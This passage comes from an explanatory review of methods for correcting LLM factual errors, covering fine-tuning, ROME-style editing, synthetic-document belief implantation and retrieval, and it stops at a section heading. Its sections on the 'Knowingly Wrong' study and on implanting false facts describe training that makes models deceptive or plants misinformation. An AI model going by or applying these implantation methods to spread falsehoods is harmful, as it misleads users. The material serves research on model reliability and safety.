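The models that hallucinated more also attended less to the person's name when they began to state the fact. A model that attends little to the name has to rely on the rest of the question, which may indicate only that the answer should be a university. This would explain why the damage spread mainly through shared wording. Training on unknown facts in one reasoning task lowered accuracy by 16.6 points on similarly worded tasks with a different meaning, but by only 6.7 points on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

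Dang and colleagues' remedy, KnownPatch, saves some known facts for the end of training. When these made up 20% of the data, accuracy on the test people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples in throughout training worked less well. The method also helped with attributes that the final examples didn't cover. A developer who uses it to add knowledge would still have to check that the final stage doesn't weaken the model's knowledge of the new facts.

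### Teaching the facts before the task

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a task and the facts in its examples at the same time. Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024), in *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, separate the two. Suppose one of the training examples is a biography of John Estes, whom the model has never encountered. Their method, Prereq-Tune, works as follows:

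1. Split the biography into separate statements, paraphrase each one several times, and train a "knowledge" LoRA on them. The model now knows about Estes.
2. Freeze that add-on and train a second, "skill" LoRA to write the biography. The model already has the facts, so it has no reason to learn to make them up.
3. Remove the knowledge LoRA and keep the skill LoRA. The model now writes biographies from what it learned in pre-training.

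The training facts can be fictional. In one version, several knowledge LoRAs contain different facts about the same invented person, and the skill LoRA has to produce the biography that matches whichever one is loaded. This rewards the model for using the facts in that LoRA and not for making a generic guess.

With Llama 3 8B, 45.3% of the claims in Prereq-Tune's biographies of real people were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary fine-tuning on real biographies. Training on the fictional biographies without the first step gave only 15.4%. Prereq-Tune's biographies were shorter, averaging 16 claims instead of 21, which implies about the same number of correct claims, around seven, but about nine wrong ones instead of 14. On short questions, accuracy rose only from 46.4% to 47.9%.

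Removing the knowledge LoRA also removes the new facts, so the standard method prevents damage but doesn't teach the model anything new. A developer could leave the knowledge LoRA attached. Liu and colleagues tested this with two knowledge LoRAs containing different facts about fictional people. For example, Mira Telka was an astrophysicist in one and an architect in the other. With either one attached, the model gave the matching answers to about 95% of the questions about these people, even though the skill LoRA had not been trained on them or with either knowledge LoRA. But the questions covered only fictional people, so the test doesn't show whether an attached knowledge LoRA damages the model's knowledge of real facts.

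Another approach starts with facts the model can already recall sometimes. In *Gradual Learning* (2024), Li, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2 7B on such facts, then checked which others it could now answer. About 31% of the facts it had previously produced only in random samples moved to a better-known category, compared with 3.4% of the unknown facts. Some of these changes were due to chance, since retesting an unchanged model also moves some facts between categories. The method then trains the model again on the newly accessible facts, along with some well-known ones to prevent forgetting. This method seems more useful for recall failures than for missing knowledge.

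### Softening doubtful words in the training answers

Removing unknown claims from training answers can cost a model many of its supported claims, as Recall Rewrite did. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, keep the text but discourage the model from becoming too confident in its doubtful parts. Their method marks the words that state facts and gives each sentence a risk score from 0 to 1. If a sentence depends on a riskier one, it takes on the higher score. During fine-tuning, an extra penalty applies to the marked words:

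risk × −log(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the word in the training answer. The penalty grows as the model becomes more certain. It applies only if the word is already the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability was multiplied by one minus the risk.

Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 90% and the runner-up 5%. At a risk of 0.5, the test would lower the word to 45% and raise the runner-up to 27.5%. The word still leads, so the penalty applies. At a risk of 0.8, the word would fall to 18% and the runner-up would rise to 41%, so the penalty doesn't apply. This rule is meant to stop the penalty from teaching the model a different answer, but it also turns the penalty off for the words with the highest risk.

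The gains over ordinary fine-tuning were modest. The average score on three factual tests rose from 74.0 to 74.5 for Qwen3 4B, from 73.0 to 75.7 for Qwen3 8B and from 71.5 to 72.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. Average scores on general tests rose too. But for Qwen3 4B, two of the four penalty strengths that Xu and colleagues tried gave a lower factual score than ordinary fine-tuning, so its half-point gain may be noise.

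Two of the three factual tests gave the model retrieved passages along with the question, and the third checked whether its answer agreed with a reference text, so none measured memory alone. PRISM is for developers who want to use imperfect example answers without having the model absorb every claim in them, and it doesn't teach missing facts.

### Training a model against what it already holds

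The methods so far mostly deal with facts the model doesn't know. Updates that contradict a fact it already holds may change more than its factual answers. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues reported in *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026) that fine-tuning a model to state things it "believes" to be false can cause broad *misalignment*, meaning harmful or deceptive behavior on unrelated questions. They estimated belief from the probabilities a model gave to multiple-choice answers and from a linear probe.

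They first fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about math, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. A mildly wrong trivia answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and an extremely wrong one had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on wrong math answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. The models gave wrong answers in ordinary replies but still tended to favor the right ones in multiple choice.

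Nobody would deliberately update a model with nonsense, so the researchers also tried changing one fact at a time. They started with 20 facts and kept the 12 that the model clearly held as true. For each fact, they had the model answer 120 questions as if a false version were true, such as that Britain had voted to remain in the European Union. They prompted it in two ways:

- **Instructed-false.** The prompt told the model to give incorrect answers based on the false claim and never acknowledge that it was false.
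- **Immersive-false.** The prompt described a world in which the claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew the claim to be true.

They then removed the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the answers alone. Both versions taught it to state the false fact, but the instructed version caused more misalignment for at least 11 of the 12 facts. With that version, misalignment was greater when the probe showed that the model still favored the true fact after training. The correlation was 0.96 on one set of unrelated questions and 0.77 on another. Training on true versions of the facts left misalignment at its usual level.

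Screening the training data didn't reveal the problem. A safety classifier and a language-model judge each flagged less than 3% of the answers in any of the false datasets, though they flagged most answers in datasets of harmful medical or financial advice.

The experiment can't establish that a conflict with existing knowledge causes the misalignment. A model told to answer incorrectly may write in a subtly different style, and a simple classifier told the two kinds of answer apart by their wording 89% of the time. Training could pass on that style along with the false fact. The researchers also used only LoRA fine-tuning and models from the Qwen and Gemma families.

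The risk to ordinary updates is also uncertain because every harmful update in the study was false. A true update can still contradict what a model learned, as when a new person takes office after the model was trained. Davidson and colleagues found that updates can leave models in a "multi-verse" state, in which they accept both the old and the new answer. This resembles the state that Villegas-Suarez and colleagues associate with misalignment. Their results suggest that an update should explain what changed and why, so that the new fact fits with the rest of what the model has learned.

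The researchers dropped eight facts about events after the model's training data ended. The model was missing these facts, so it had no earlier answers for them to contradict. The researchers did not test whether teaching a model about such events causes misalignment.

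## Writing facts into the weights by direct edits or synthetic documents

Fine-tuning on new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. Two other methods also put facts into the weights. *Model editing* computes a small change to the weights for one or a few facts. *Synthetic-document training* uses a model to write many texts that state or imply a fact, then trains on them much as in pre-training.

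### How ROME moves the Space Needle to Paris

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). In one example, they teach a model that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. Researchers often test editing with false facts because the model can't have learned them in pre-training. The method has four steps:

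1. **Find the layer.** The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. They ran it again with noise added to the subject, "Space Needle," which made "Seattle" less likely. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring one saved activation at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Feed-forward layers contributed most of this effect.
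2. **Compute a key for the subject.** Inside a feed-forward layer, one matrix produces the subject's key. The researchers put "Space Needle" after 50 short random texts and averaged the keys to get *k*\*.
3. **Compute a value for the new fact.** A second matrix, *W*, turns the key into a value, which carries what the model recalls about the subject. A numerical search finds a value *v*\* that makes the model answer "Paris." The search also penalizes changes to how the model completes "Space Needle is a," so that the model's general idea of the Space Needle stays the same.
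4. **Change the matrix.** The new matrix is

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

Here *Wk*\* is the old value, so *v*\* − *Wk*\* is the change the edit has to make. The matrix *C* describes how keys vary across a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying *Ŵ* by *k*\* cancels the denominator and gives exactly *v*\*. The update is "rank-one" because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

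The formula also shows what happens to other subjects. For a subject with key *k*, the layer's output changes by

(*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

If the fraction is zero, nothing changes. If it is 0.1 for another Seattle landmark, that landmark gets a tenth of the change meant for the Space Needle. Kaplan and colleagues attributed the forgetting in fine-tuning to a similar overlap between keys. ROME reduces the overlap by using *C*⁻¹, which gives less weight to features that many keys share.

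Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts, applying each edit separately. The new answer became more likely than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects whose correct answer was still the old one, that answer was more likely than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also scored 100% on the original prompts, but only 40.4% on the similar subjects. These scores compare only two answers, so a third might still be more likely than either.

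ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still name it when asked for Seattle's iconic landmark. Meng and colleagues intended the method for studying how models store facts, not for updating facts at scale. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) adds that ROME edits a preset layer, such as layer 6 in GPT-J, chosen from the average results of step 1, rather than searching for the best layer for each fact.

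### Making room for many edits

Later methods are designed to edit many facts. MEMIT, which Meng and others built on ROME, computes a batch of edits together. AlphaEdit limits each update to directions that should leave the layer's output for other facts unchanged.

Other methods leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits separately. GRACE keeps a codebook of edits and adjusts a layer's output when a question matches one of them. *Scalable Model Editing via Customized Expert Networks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2024) trains a separate copy of one feed-forward matrix for each fact, along with a neuron that recognizes questions about that fact. If the highest activation among these neurons passes a threshold, the model uses the matching matrix. Otherwise it uses the original.

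With this design, one edit can't overwrite another, but storage grows quickly. In Llama 2 7B, such a matrix contains about 45 million numbers. A thousand of them would contain 45 billion, more than six times as many as the whole model.

### Testing edits on real hallucinations

A good test of editing should start with facts the model gets wrong, but Llama 2 7B answered 37% to 61% of the questions on three older tests correctly before any editing. Huang, Chen and colleagues therefore built HalluEditBench from models' own errors (*Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, 2024). They turned facts from Wikidata into questions and kept those that a model answered wrongly. The benchmark has more than 6,000 of these errors, about 2,000 for each of three models, across 26 topics.

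One example concerns OpenAI's chief scientist. The model names Ilya Sutskever, and the edit should change this to Jakub Pachocki. Five measures show whether it worked:

- **Efficacy.** Does the model now answer "Jakub Pachocki" to the original question? Every model starts at 0%.
- **Generalization.** Does it also answer correctly when the question is rephrased, reversed, multiple choice or yes-or-no?
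- **Portability.** Can it use the fact to answer a question that takes more steps? The chief scientist's country of birth should change from Russia to Poland.
- **Locality.** Does it give the same answer as before to a related question that the edit shouldn't affect, such as who OpenAI's CEO is?
- **Robustness.** Does it keep the new answer when a user says that it is wrong, for up to ten turns?

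Huang and colleagues compared seven methods. Three of them, FT-L, FT-M and LoRA, are forms of fine-tuning. Another, in-context editing, puts the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights.

| Method | Efficacy rank | Generalization | Locality on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1 | Fell on every question type | Below 40% |
| In-context editing | 2 | Improved | About 60% on Llama |
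| LoRA | 3 | Fell on some question types | Below 40% |
| ROME | 4 | Little gain or a loss | Below 40% |
| MEMIT | 5 | Little gain or a loss | Below 40% |
| FT-M | 6 | Little gain or a loss | About 80% on Mistral |
| FT-L | 7 | Fell on some question types | Below 40% |

FT-M scored almost 100% on the older tests, but on this one its efficacy was only about 60% for two of the three models. In-context editing slightly improved portability over the unedited model, while the other methods mostly reduced it. An edited model may therefore name Pachocki but still get his country of birth wrong.

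Robustness depended heavily on the model. It fell quickly for every method in Llama 2 7B, but ROME and MEMIT edits held up well in the other two models. GRACE and in-context editing had the highest efficacy, but their new answers were among the easiest to reverse by challenging the model.

The locality score counts any changed answer as damage, even if the model replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Some of the hallucinations may have been recall failures, since the unedited models answered other versions of some questions correctly. But the models could have guessed some of the yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers.

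### What happens when the model has to write the whole answer

Many tests of model editing are easier than actual use. A common test uses *teacher forcing*, in which the model receives the right answer as part of its input and predicts each token separately (*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, 2026). *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", whose answer is Horacio Coppola. Even if the model would have started with the wrong name, a teacher-forced test supplies "Horacio" before checking the next token. It also ignores anything the model would have written after "Coppola."

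The researchers instead had models write complete answers, which another model graded. They used questions that the models had answered wrongly before editing, and tested one edit at a time. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B on their new benchmark, QAEdit.

| Method | Usual editing test | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.7% | 69.1% |
| MEMIT | 96.7% | 64.9% |
| FT-M | 100% | 56.0% |
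| WISE | 91.0% | 12.1% |
| GRACE | 99.9% | 1.8% |

GRACE and WISE, which store edits in separate memory, often gave the right answer and then added false information. Yet GRACE ranked first for efficacy in HalluEditBench, so its score depends greatly on how its answers are scored. Putting instructions before the question also lowered GRACE's score from 99.8% to 41.2%, even under the usual scoring.

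### Thousands of edits in a row

A deployed model needs new corrections all the time. *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) explains that a sequence of edits is harder than a single one because small unintended changes accumulate and later edits can partly overwrite earlier ones. When Yang, Sun and colleagues made 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate dropped to about 10%.

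*MEMOIR* (2025) reports tests of even longer sequences of edits in Llama 3, using a method designed to limit overwriting. These are the results after 7,000 edits.

| Method | Edited facts right | Rephrased questions right | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| WISE | 59% | 57% | 100% |
| GRACE | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 92% | 85% | 99% |

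After 15,000 edits, MEMOIR still got 87% of the edited facts right. But GRACE's perfect score suggests that this test was easier to pass than one that grades complete answers, so MEMOIR might do worse in ordinary use.

An editing method has to change the target facts as well as preserve others. In *HiEdit* (2026), which tested 8,000 successive edits, some methods preserved unrelated answers well on one dataset only because so few of their edits succeeded.

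Much shorter sequences of edits can also cause problems. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) measured how well models followed instructions after successive edits with its own method, RoSE. On Llama 3.1 8B, the overall score fell from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40. *EtCon* (2025) adds a reinforcement-learning stage to consolidate edits and uses GPT-4.1 to grade the model's answers after successive edits.

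*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) teaches new facts through stories and reasoning questions instead of isolated statements. It added facts in five batches. The model gradually got worse on earlier batches, but the drop was modest, and its score on a broad knowledge test did not fall. Stories helped with every dataset and training method tested.

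### Why repeating one sentence is not enough

A model can memorize the sentence "Jakub Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI" and still fail when asked who Pachocki is. Training it on more varied texts gives it more ways to recall the fact. For example, a news story might report his appointment, an interview might introduce him by title, and a conference program might list the title beside his name.

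In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of studying the same documents. In Active Reading, a model first proposes strategies for studying a document, such as building a timeline, making an analogy or linking the facts to something it already knows. It then writes a new text using each strategy. In the task-specific version, the prompt also describes the kind of test to prepare for, such as a trivia contest.

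The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on each kind of text, mixed with 10% ordinary pre-training data to limit damage. They tested it, without giving it any documents, on 3,449 obscure questions based on Wikipedia and on questions about companies' financial reports. The finance column covers only questions that mainly require finding a fact.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Finance questions |
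|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, task-specific | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| No extra training, but given the right document | 65.9% | 84.7% |

On Wikipedia questions, Active Reading worked as well as giving the untrained model the right document. But a larger model given the document scored 90.6%, so retrieval with a strong model was still much better.

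Each synthetic approach generated about 4 billion words, or over a million for every Wikipedia question. Adding more paraphrases stopped helping early, while Active Reading kept improving up to the full 4 billion words.

The Active Reading texts repeated less of each other's wording, and Lin and colleagues think this variety is why the method worked better. Answer coverage doesn't explain the difference, because in a sample of 100 questions, the synthetic questions and answers covered slightly more than the Active Reading texts did. The 8B model also scored higher after training on its own texts (66.3%) than after training on texts from a stronger 70B model (62.3%).

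### Connecting the facts in a small collection

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduced EntiGraph, a method for small collections of documents. A model lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes about how each pair or group of three is related. Twenty items make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the model can write many different texts from even a short document.

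The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo to turn 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, into 455 million tokens of new text. They trained Llama 3 8B on this text and some ordinary pre-training data. They then asked it 4,609 four-option questions without giving it the source texts.

Training with EntiGraph raised the model's accuracy from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original articles alone slightly lowered its accuracy, and training on paraphrases of them helped much less than EntiGraph did. The EntiGraph-trained model also scored higher than GPT-4, which reached 51.3% without the articles, so GPT-4's prior knowledge of them can't fully explain the result.

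EntiGraph adds no facts that the source doesn't support, but it still helps, possibly because its synthetic texts state connections that the source only implies. Suppose one passage links a scientist to a laboratory, and another links the laboratory to a city. Training on both may teach each link without teaching the link between the scientist and the city, which a synthetic text can state directly.

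The researchers modeled this process with a formula for accuracy after *t* rounds of writing:

accuracy ≈ *p* + *D*(1 − Σ *μ*ⱼ(1 − *a*ⱼ)ᵗ).

Here *p* is the share of links that the source states, and *D* is the further share that a reader could work out from it. The links in *D* fall into groups. Group *j* contains a share *μ*ⱼ of them, and each link in it has probability *a*ⱼ of appearing in each round. Easy links tend to appear sooner than hard ones, so progress starts fast and then levels off. A link that no one could work out from the source never appears, however much text the model writes. In the experiment, accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each further gain took many times more text.

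Retrieval alone raised the untrained model's accuracy to 60.4%. Combining retrieval with training raised accuracy to 62.6%, so the knowledge from training helped even when the model had the relevant text.

### Scaling from a few documents to all of Wikipedia

Teaching a model a large collection of articles is harder than teaching it a small one. When Lin and colleagues added 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to their training set, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. The model often gave wrong but related answers. When asked who won the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, it named Geoffrey Hinton, who had won in another year.

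The researchers restored most of the lost accuracy by raising the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, from 0.00001 to 0.0003, and by mixing in much more ordinary pre-training data. The extra data protected the model's other abilities and also helped it learn the target facts, though the researchers could not explain why.

They then generated 1 trillion tokens from 6 million Wikipedia articles. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model, WikiExpert, scored 23.5% on SimpleQA, the full set of obscure questions, compared with 7.3% for the original Llama model and 17.1% for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. But even after training on 8 trillion tokens in total, it missed more than three-quarters of the questions.

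### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

A model may repeat a new fact when asked but ignore it elsewhere. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this with 24 false facts. Some were plausible news events, such as a golfer turning down a new league. Others were subtle technical errors, and a few, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic science.

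For each fact, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. A model then turned the description into 40,000 synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages. The researchers used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They compared this method with AlphaEdit and with the most convincing prompts they could find.

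One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests covered three aspects of what the researchers call *belief depth*:

- **Use in other tasks.** When the model writes code for a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget, does it assume the higher temperature? Models did this after document training or prompting, but AlphaEdit mostly failed.
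- **Resistance to challenge.** Does the model keep its answer when told that its training included something false, or when another model argues against it for four turns? Document training usually held up, while prompted models often gave in.
- **Internal activity.** Does a probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classify the new fact as true? It usually did after document training or prompting, and it classified the original fact as false.

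The last result differs from that of Davidson and colleagues, whose models accepted both the old and new answers after training on plain sentences. Detailed documents may help a model replace the old fact because they describe a world in which the new one fits. But the two studies used different tests, so this is only a possible explanation.

Implanted facts that contradicted basic science held up much less well. The model might use the false law of gravity to solve a problem, then identify it as false when asked to criticize a text. A stricter probe could also distinguish most implanted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones. The comparison may be unfair to AlphaEdit because the researchers had to break each detailed story into simple statements it could edit.

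Models usually adopted plausible facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Variety mattered, as in Lin and colleagues' work. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with paraphrases, the model still did well on direct questions but was much less likely to use the fact in other tasks.

The training also made models bring up the new fact where it didn't belong. After learning a false story about the drug Relyvrio, a model might mention it when asked for career advice in health policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced this problem. Starting each document with a special label that the model wasn't trained to produce also reduced it, and the model still learned the fact.

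*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests whether training can make a model accept whatever facts its prompt lists, which would let a developer update facts without retraining. This training worked better than ordinary prompting, but when repeatedly challenged, the model gave up the facts more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

### Capacity, cost and undoing a change

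These methods suit different numbers of facts.

| Method | Facts it suits | Main cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed edit, such as ROME | One or a few simple facts | A short calculation for each fact | Subtract the saved change |
| Separate memory, such as GRACE | Thousands, if questions match the stored ones | Extra storage for each fact | Delete the entry |
| Documents about one fact | A few detailed facts | Thousands of documents and a training run | Remove the LoRA |
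| Documents about a collection | Many connected facts | Up to billions of words and a long training run | Restore an earlier copy of the model |

Writing 40,000 documents about one fact cost Slocum and colleagues about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. For 1,000 separate facts, the documents would cost $16,000 to $80,000, not including training. Covering related facts together is cheaper. At $4 per million tokens, the rate for the $80 set, EntiGraph's 455 million tokens would cost about $1,800 for all 265 articles, although its researchers used a different model.

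ROME edits are easy to reverse if the developer saves each change. Without a record, someone first has to find the edit. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows that ROME's rank-one change leaves a pattern in the weights that can reveal the edited layer and the type of fact. Removing a LoRA removes every fact it contains, so the developer would have to retrain or make another edit to remove just one.

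### The same tools can implant falsehoods

None of these methods checks whether a fact is true. Meng and colleagues warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias to a model. Synthetic documents may work even better for this, because a model trained on them can generate details that support the false claim.

Models also don't reliably discount untrustworthy training documents. Slocum and colleagues attributed the documents to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the source made little difference to what the model learned. Labeling every document as false information meant to mislead a model weakened its learning of the most absurd claims but had little or no effect on the plausible ones.

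A developer can also write false facts into the weights by accident. If the source gives the wrong birthday for Adam Tauman Kalai, thousands of synthetic documents will repeat it. The model that writes the documents can also add errors. Yang, Band and colleagues found none when they checked some of EntiGraph's texts by hand, but they warned that errors could be more common with difficult material such as research papers.

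Longer reasoning is unlikely to expose an error once it has been trained into the model. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models switched between the true and false claims while reasoning in at most 10% of cases, and when the false claim was plausible, they switched to it more often than away from it. Asking models whether they held any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact, but mainly because the training documents had described it as surprising. It is safest to check a fact before generating the documents, when there is only one source to correct.

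## Choosing a remedy and testing that the correction holds

Once a developer has confirmed the right answer, the main choice is whether to put it in the model's prompt or in its weights. Researchers have compared the two directly since at least 2023, and putting the answer in the prompt has usually produced more accurate responses. Training the model on it can make responses faster and cheaper.

### Retrieval compared with fine-tuning

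*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) tested both methods on questions about events after the models' training. Mistral 7B answered 48% correctly with no help and 87.5% with retrieval. Fine-tuning it on text about the events raised its score to only 50–59%.

One kind of fine-tuning performed best in a newer comparison, *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026). Yang, Song and colleagues built more than 10,000 four-option questions from Wikipedia's accounts of events in 2024. Each question required the model to combine several facts.

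| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 27.6% | 27.8% | 32.6% |
| Training on the articles | 32.0% | 32.9% | 39.2% |
| Retrieval | 65.4% | 67.2% | 75.3% |
| Training on practice questions | 81.3% | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The last row overstates what fine-tuning can do for a chatbot. The practice questions came from the same collection of articles as the test questions, and the models used an added component that only picks one of the four options, so they never had to write an answer. The models may have learned the facts, the style of the questions or both from the practice.

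Training on a small collection worked better when the text was varied. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) taught Llama 2 7B the contents of 117 news articles. Training on the articles alone helped only modestly. Training on many rewrites in different styles, including question-and-answer pairs, worked about as well as retrieving the best-matching article. Without the question-and-answer pairs, it worked about as well as retrieving short extracts, which was clearly less accurate than retrieving whole articles.

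*Where Should a Document Live* (Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues, 2026) compared more methods on documents that the model had probably not seen, including patient records, company reports and IBM's technical support notes. Two of the methods, Compaction and Cartridges, save a compressed copy of the model's internal representation of a document and load it in place of the text. The table shows scores for Qwen3 8B when the system always had the right document.

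| Where the document is | Average of five tests | IBM support notes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 24.9 | 21.1 |
| In the prompt | 73.6 | 74.7 |
| Saved reading, Compaction | 73.4 | 76.0 |
| Saved reading, Cartridges | 70.6 | 75.8 |
| Weights, LoRA | 64.5 | 74.3 |
| Weights, full fine-tuning | 59.8 | 76.0 |

On the support notes, training the model on a document worked as well as having it read the document. But the researchers had trained a separate LoRA for each document, and a real system has to find the right document first. When the system retrieved passages and averaged the matching LoRAs, it scored 57.4 with one passage and 23.5 with three. A single LoRA trained on all the notes scored 40.0. Cartridges stayed at about 71 even with ten passages, but they lowered the model's general test scores by 6% on average, mostly in coding.

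The case for training therefore rests mainly on speed and cost. In these tests, a document in the prompt added 1,000 to 11,000 tokens to every question, while a fact in the weights adds none. *RING* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff for its method of training a model to answer without a search. On an 8-billion-parameter model, the strongest retrieval system scored 4.4 points higher than this method in English and 8.7 points higher in Chinese, but took about ten times as long to start answering. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of systems that fix software bugs, concludes that training suits knowledge that a system reuses often, and works best alongside retrieval.

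### A decision rule

These results, together with the side effects of each method, suggest asking six questions in order.

1. Is there a trusted source for the right answer? If not, the model should abstain or pass the question to a person. Better search won't help. *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) found that stronger retrieval sometimes led to more confident hallucinations when the collection lacked the relevant document.
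2. Does the model already hold the fact? If it passes a context test but fails ordinary questions, try a better prompt or more thinking first. This doesn't apply to a fact that has changed, because the model will recall the old answer.
3. How fast does the fact change? If it may change again before the developer can retrain and retest the model, use retrieval.
4. How often do users need it? Training is worth considering only for facts that come up constantly, as the calculation below shows.
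5. Can the developer change the weights? Many commercial models don't allow it. If the developer can, a large and stable collection justifies synthetic documents, with safeguards for old facts. Direct edits suit one or two simple facts.
6. How much harm does a wrong answer do? This determines how sure the model must be before it answers, whatever the remedy. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

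The third and fourth questions belong together. On cost alone, training pays only if

*n* × *c* > *T*,

where *n* is the number of questions that will need the facts before they next change, *c* is what retrieval adds to the cost of each question, and *T* is the cost of training and testing. Suppose retrieval adds 2,000 tokens at $1 per million, or $0.002 per question, and each round of training and testing costs $500. The company would need 250,000 such questions between changes to break even. Even then, training might not be worth it if it gave less accurate answers.

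Under the rule, retrieval is the remedy for most missing facts. It is also the easiest to reverse, because a developer can correct a document without changing the model.

### Two hundred wrong product rules

Suppose a company that sells kitchen appliances uses a support assistant that has to know 2,000 product rules, and staff find that it gets 200 of them wrong.

The staff first compare the current rulebook with older versions and find that 100 of the 200 rules have changed since the model's training. The assistant still gives the old answers. For instance, customers used to have 30 days to return an opened Tarn coffee machine, and now they have 14. Another 50 rules appear only in internal documents, so the model never saw them. A further 40 are on public help pages. The model can complete the sentences on those pages but can't answer customers' questions about them, which is a recall failure.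 The last 10 have no settled answer because two departments disagree.

The company gives the assistant a search tool for the current rulebook, which covers the first three groups. Sorting the errors still matters when a search fails, because the assistant may then try to recall one of the 40 unchanged public rules but must not answer from memory about a rule that has changed. For the 10 disputed rules, it should refer the customer to staff until the departments agree.

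The forecast uses these assumptions, with results rounded to whole rules:

- The search finds the current rule 90% of the time.
- With the rule in its prompt, the assistant answers correctly 90% of the time if the rule has changed and 95% of the time otherwise.
- When the search fails, thinking recovers half of the recall failures.
- When the assistant still has no answer, or the rule is in dispute, it abstains 80% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer.

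| Cause of the error | Rules | Fixed | Abstained | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed since training | 100 | 81 | 8 | 11 |
| Never in the training data | 50 | 43 | 4 | 3 |
| Recall failure | 40 | 36 | 2 | 2 |
| No settled answer | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 22 | 18 |

The company also has to check the 1,800 rules the assistant previously got right. Suppose retrieval sometimes brings up the wrong page, so the assistant now gets 1% of them wrong and abstains on another 2%. That adds 18 errors and 36 abstentions. Overall, wrong answers fall from 200 to 36, and right answers rise from 1,800 to 1,906. But if retrieval made the assistant get 10% of the 1,800 wrong, the 180 new errors would outnumber the 160 fixes.

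The company should record abstentions in a separate column. If they counted as correct, as in one of Becker and colleagues' scores, the assistant would get 91% on the 200 rules, although it answers only 80% of them correctly. The company should also weight each rule by how often customers ask about it, since one wrong answer about a popular machine can affect more people than ten about discontinued parts. It could include the 20 most requested rules in every prompt, so the assistant would have them even if the search missed them. At 50 tokens each, they would add 1,000 tokens per question.

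### Replacing the old rule

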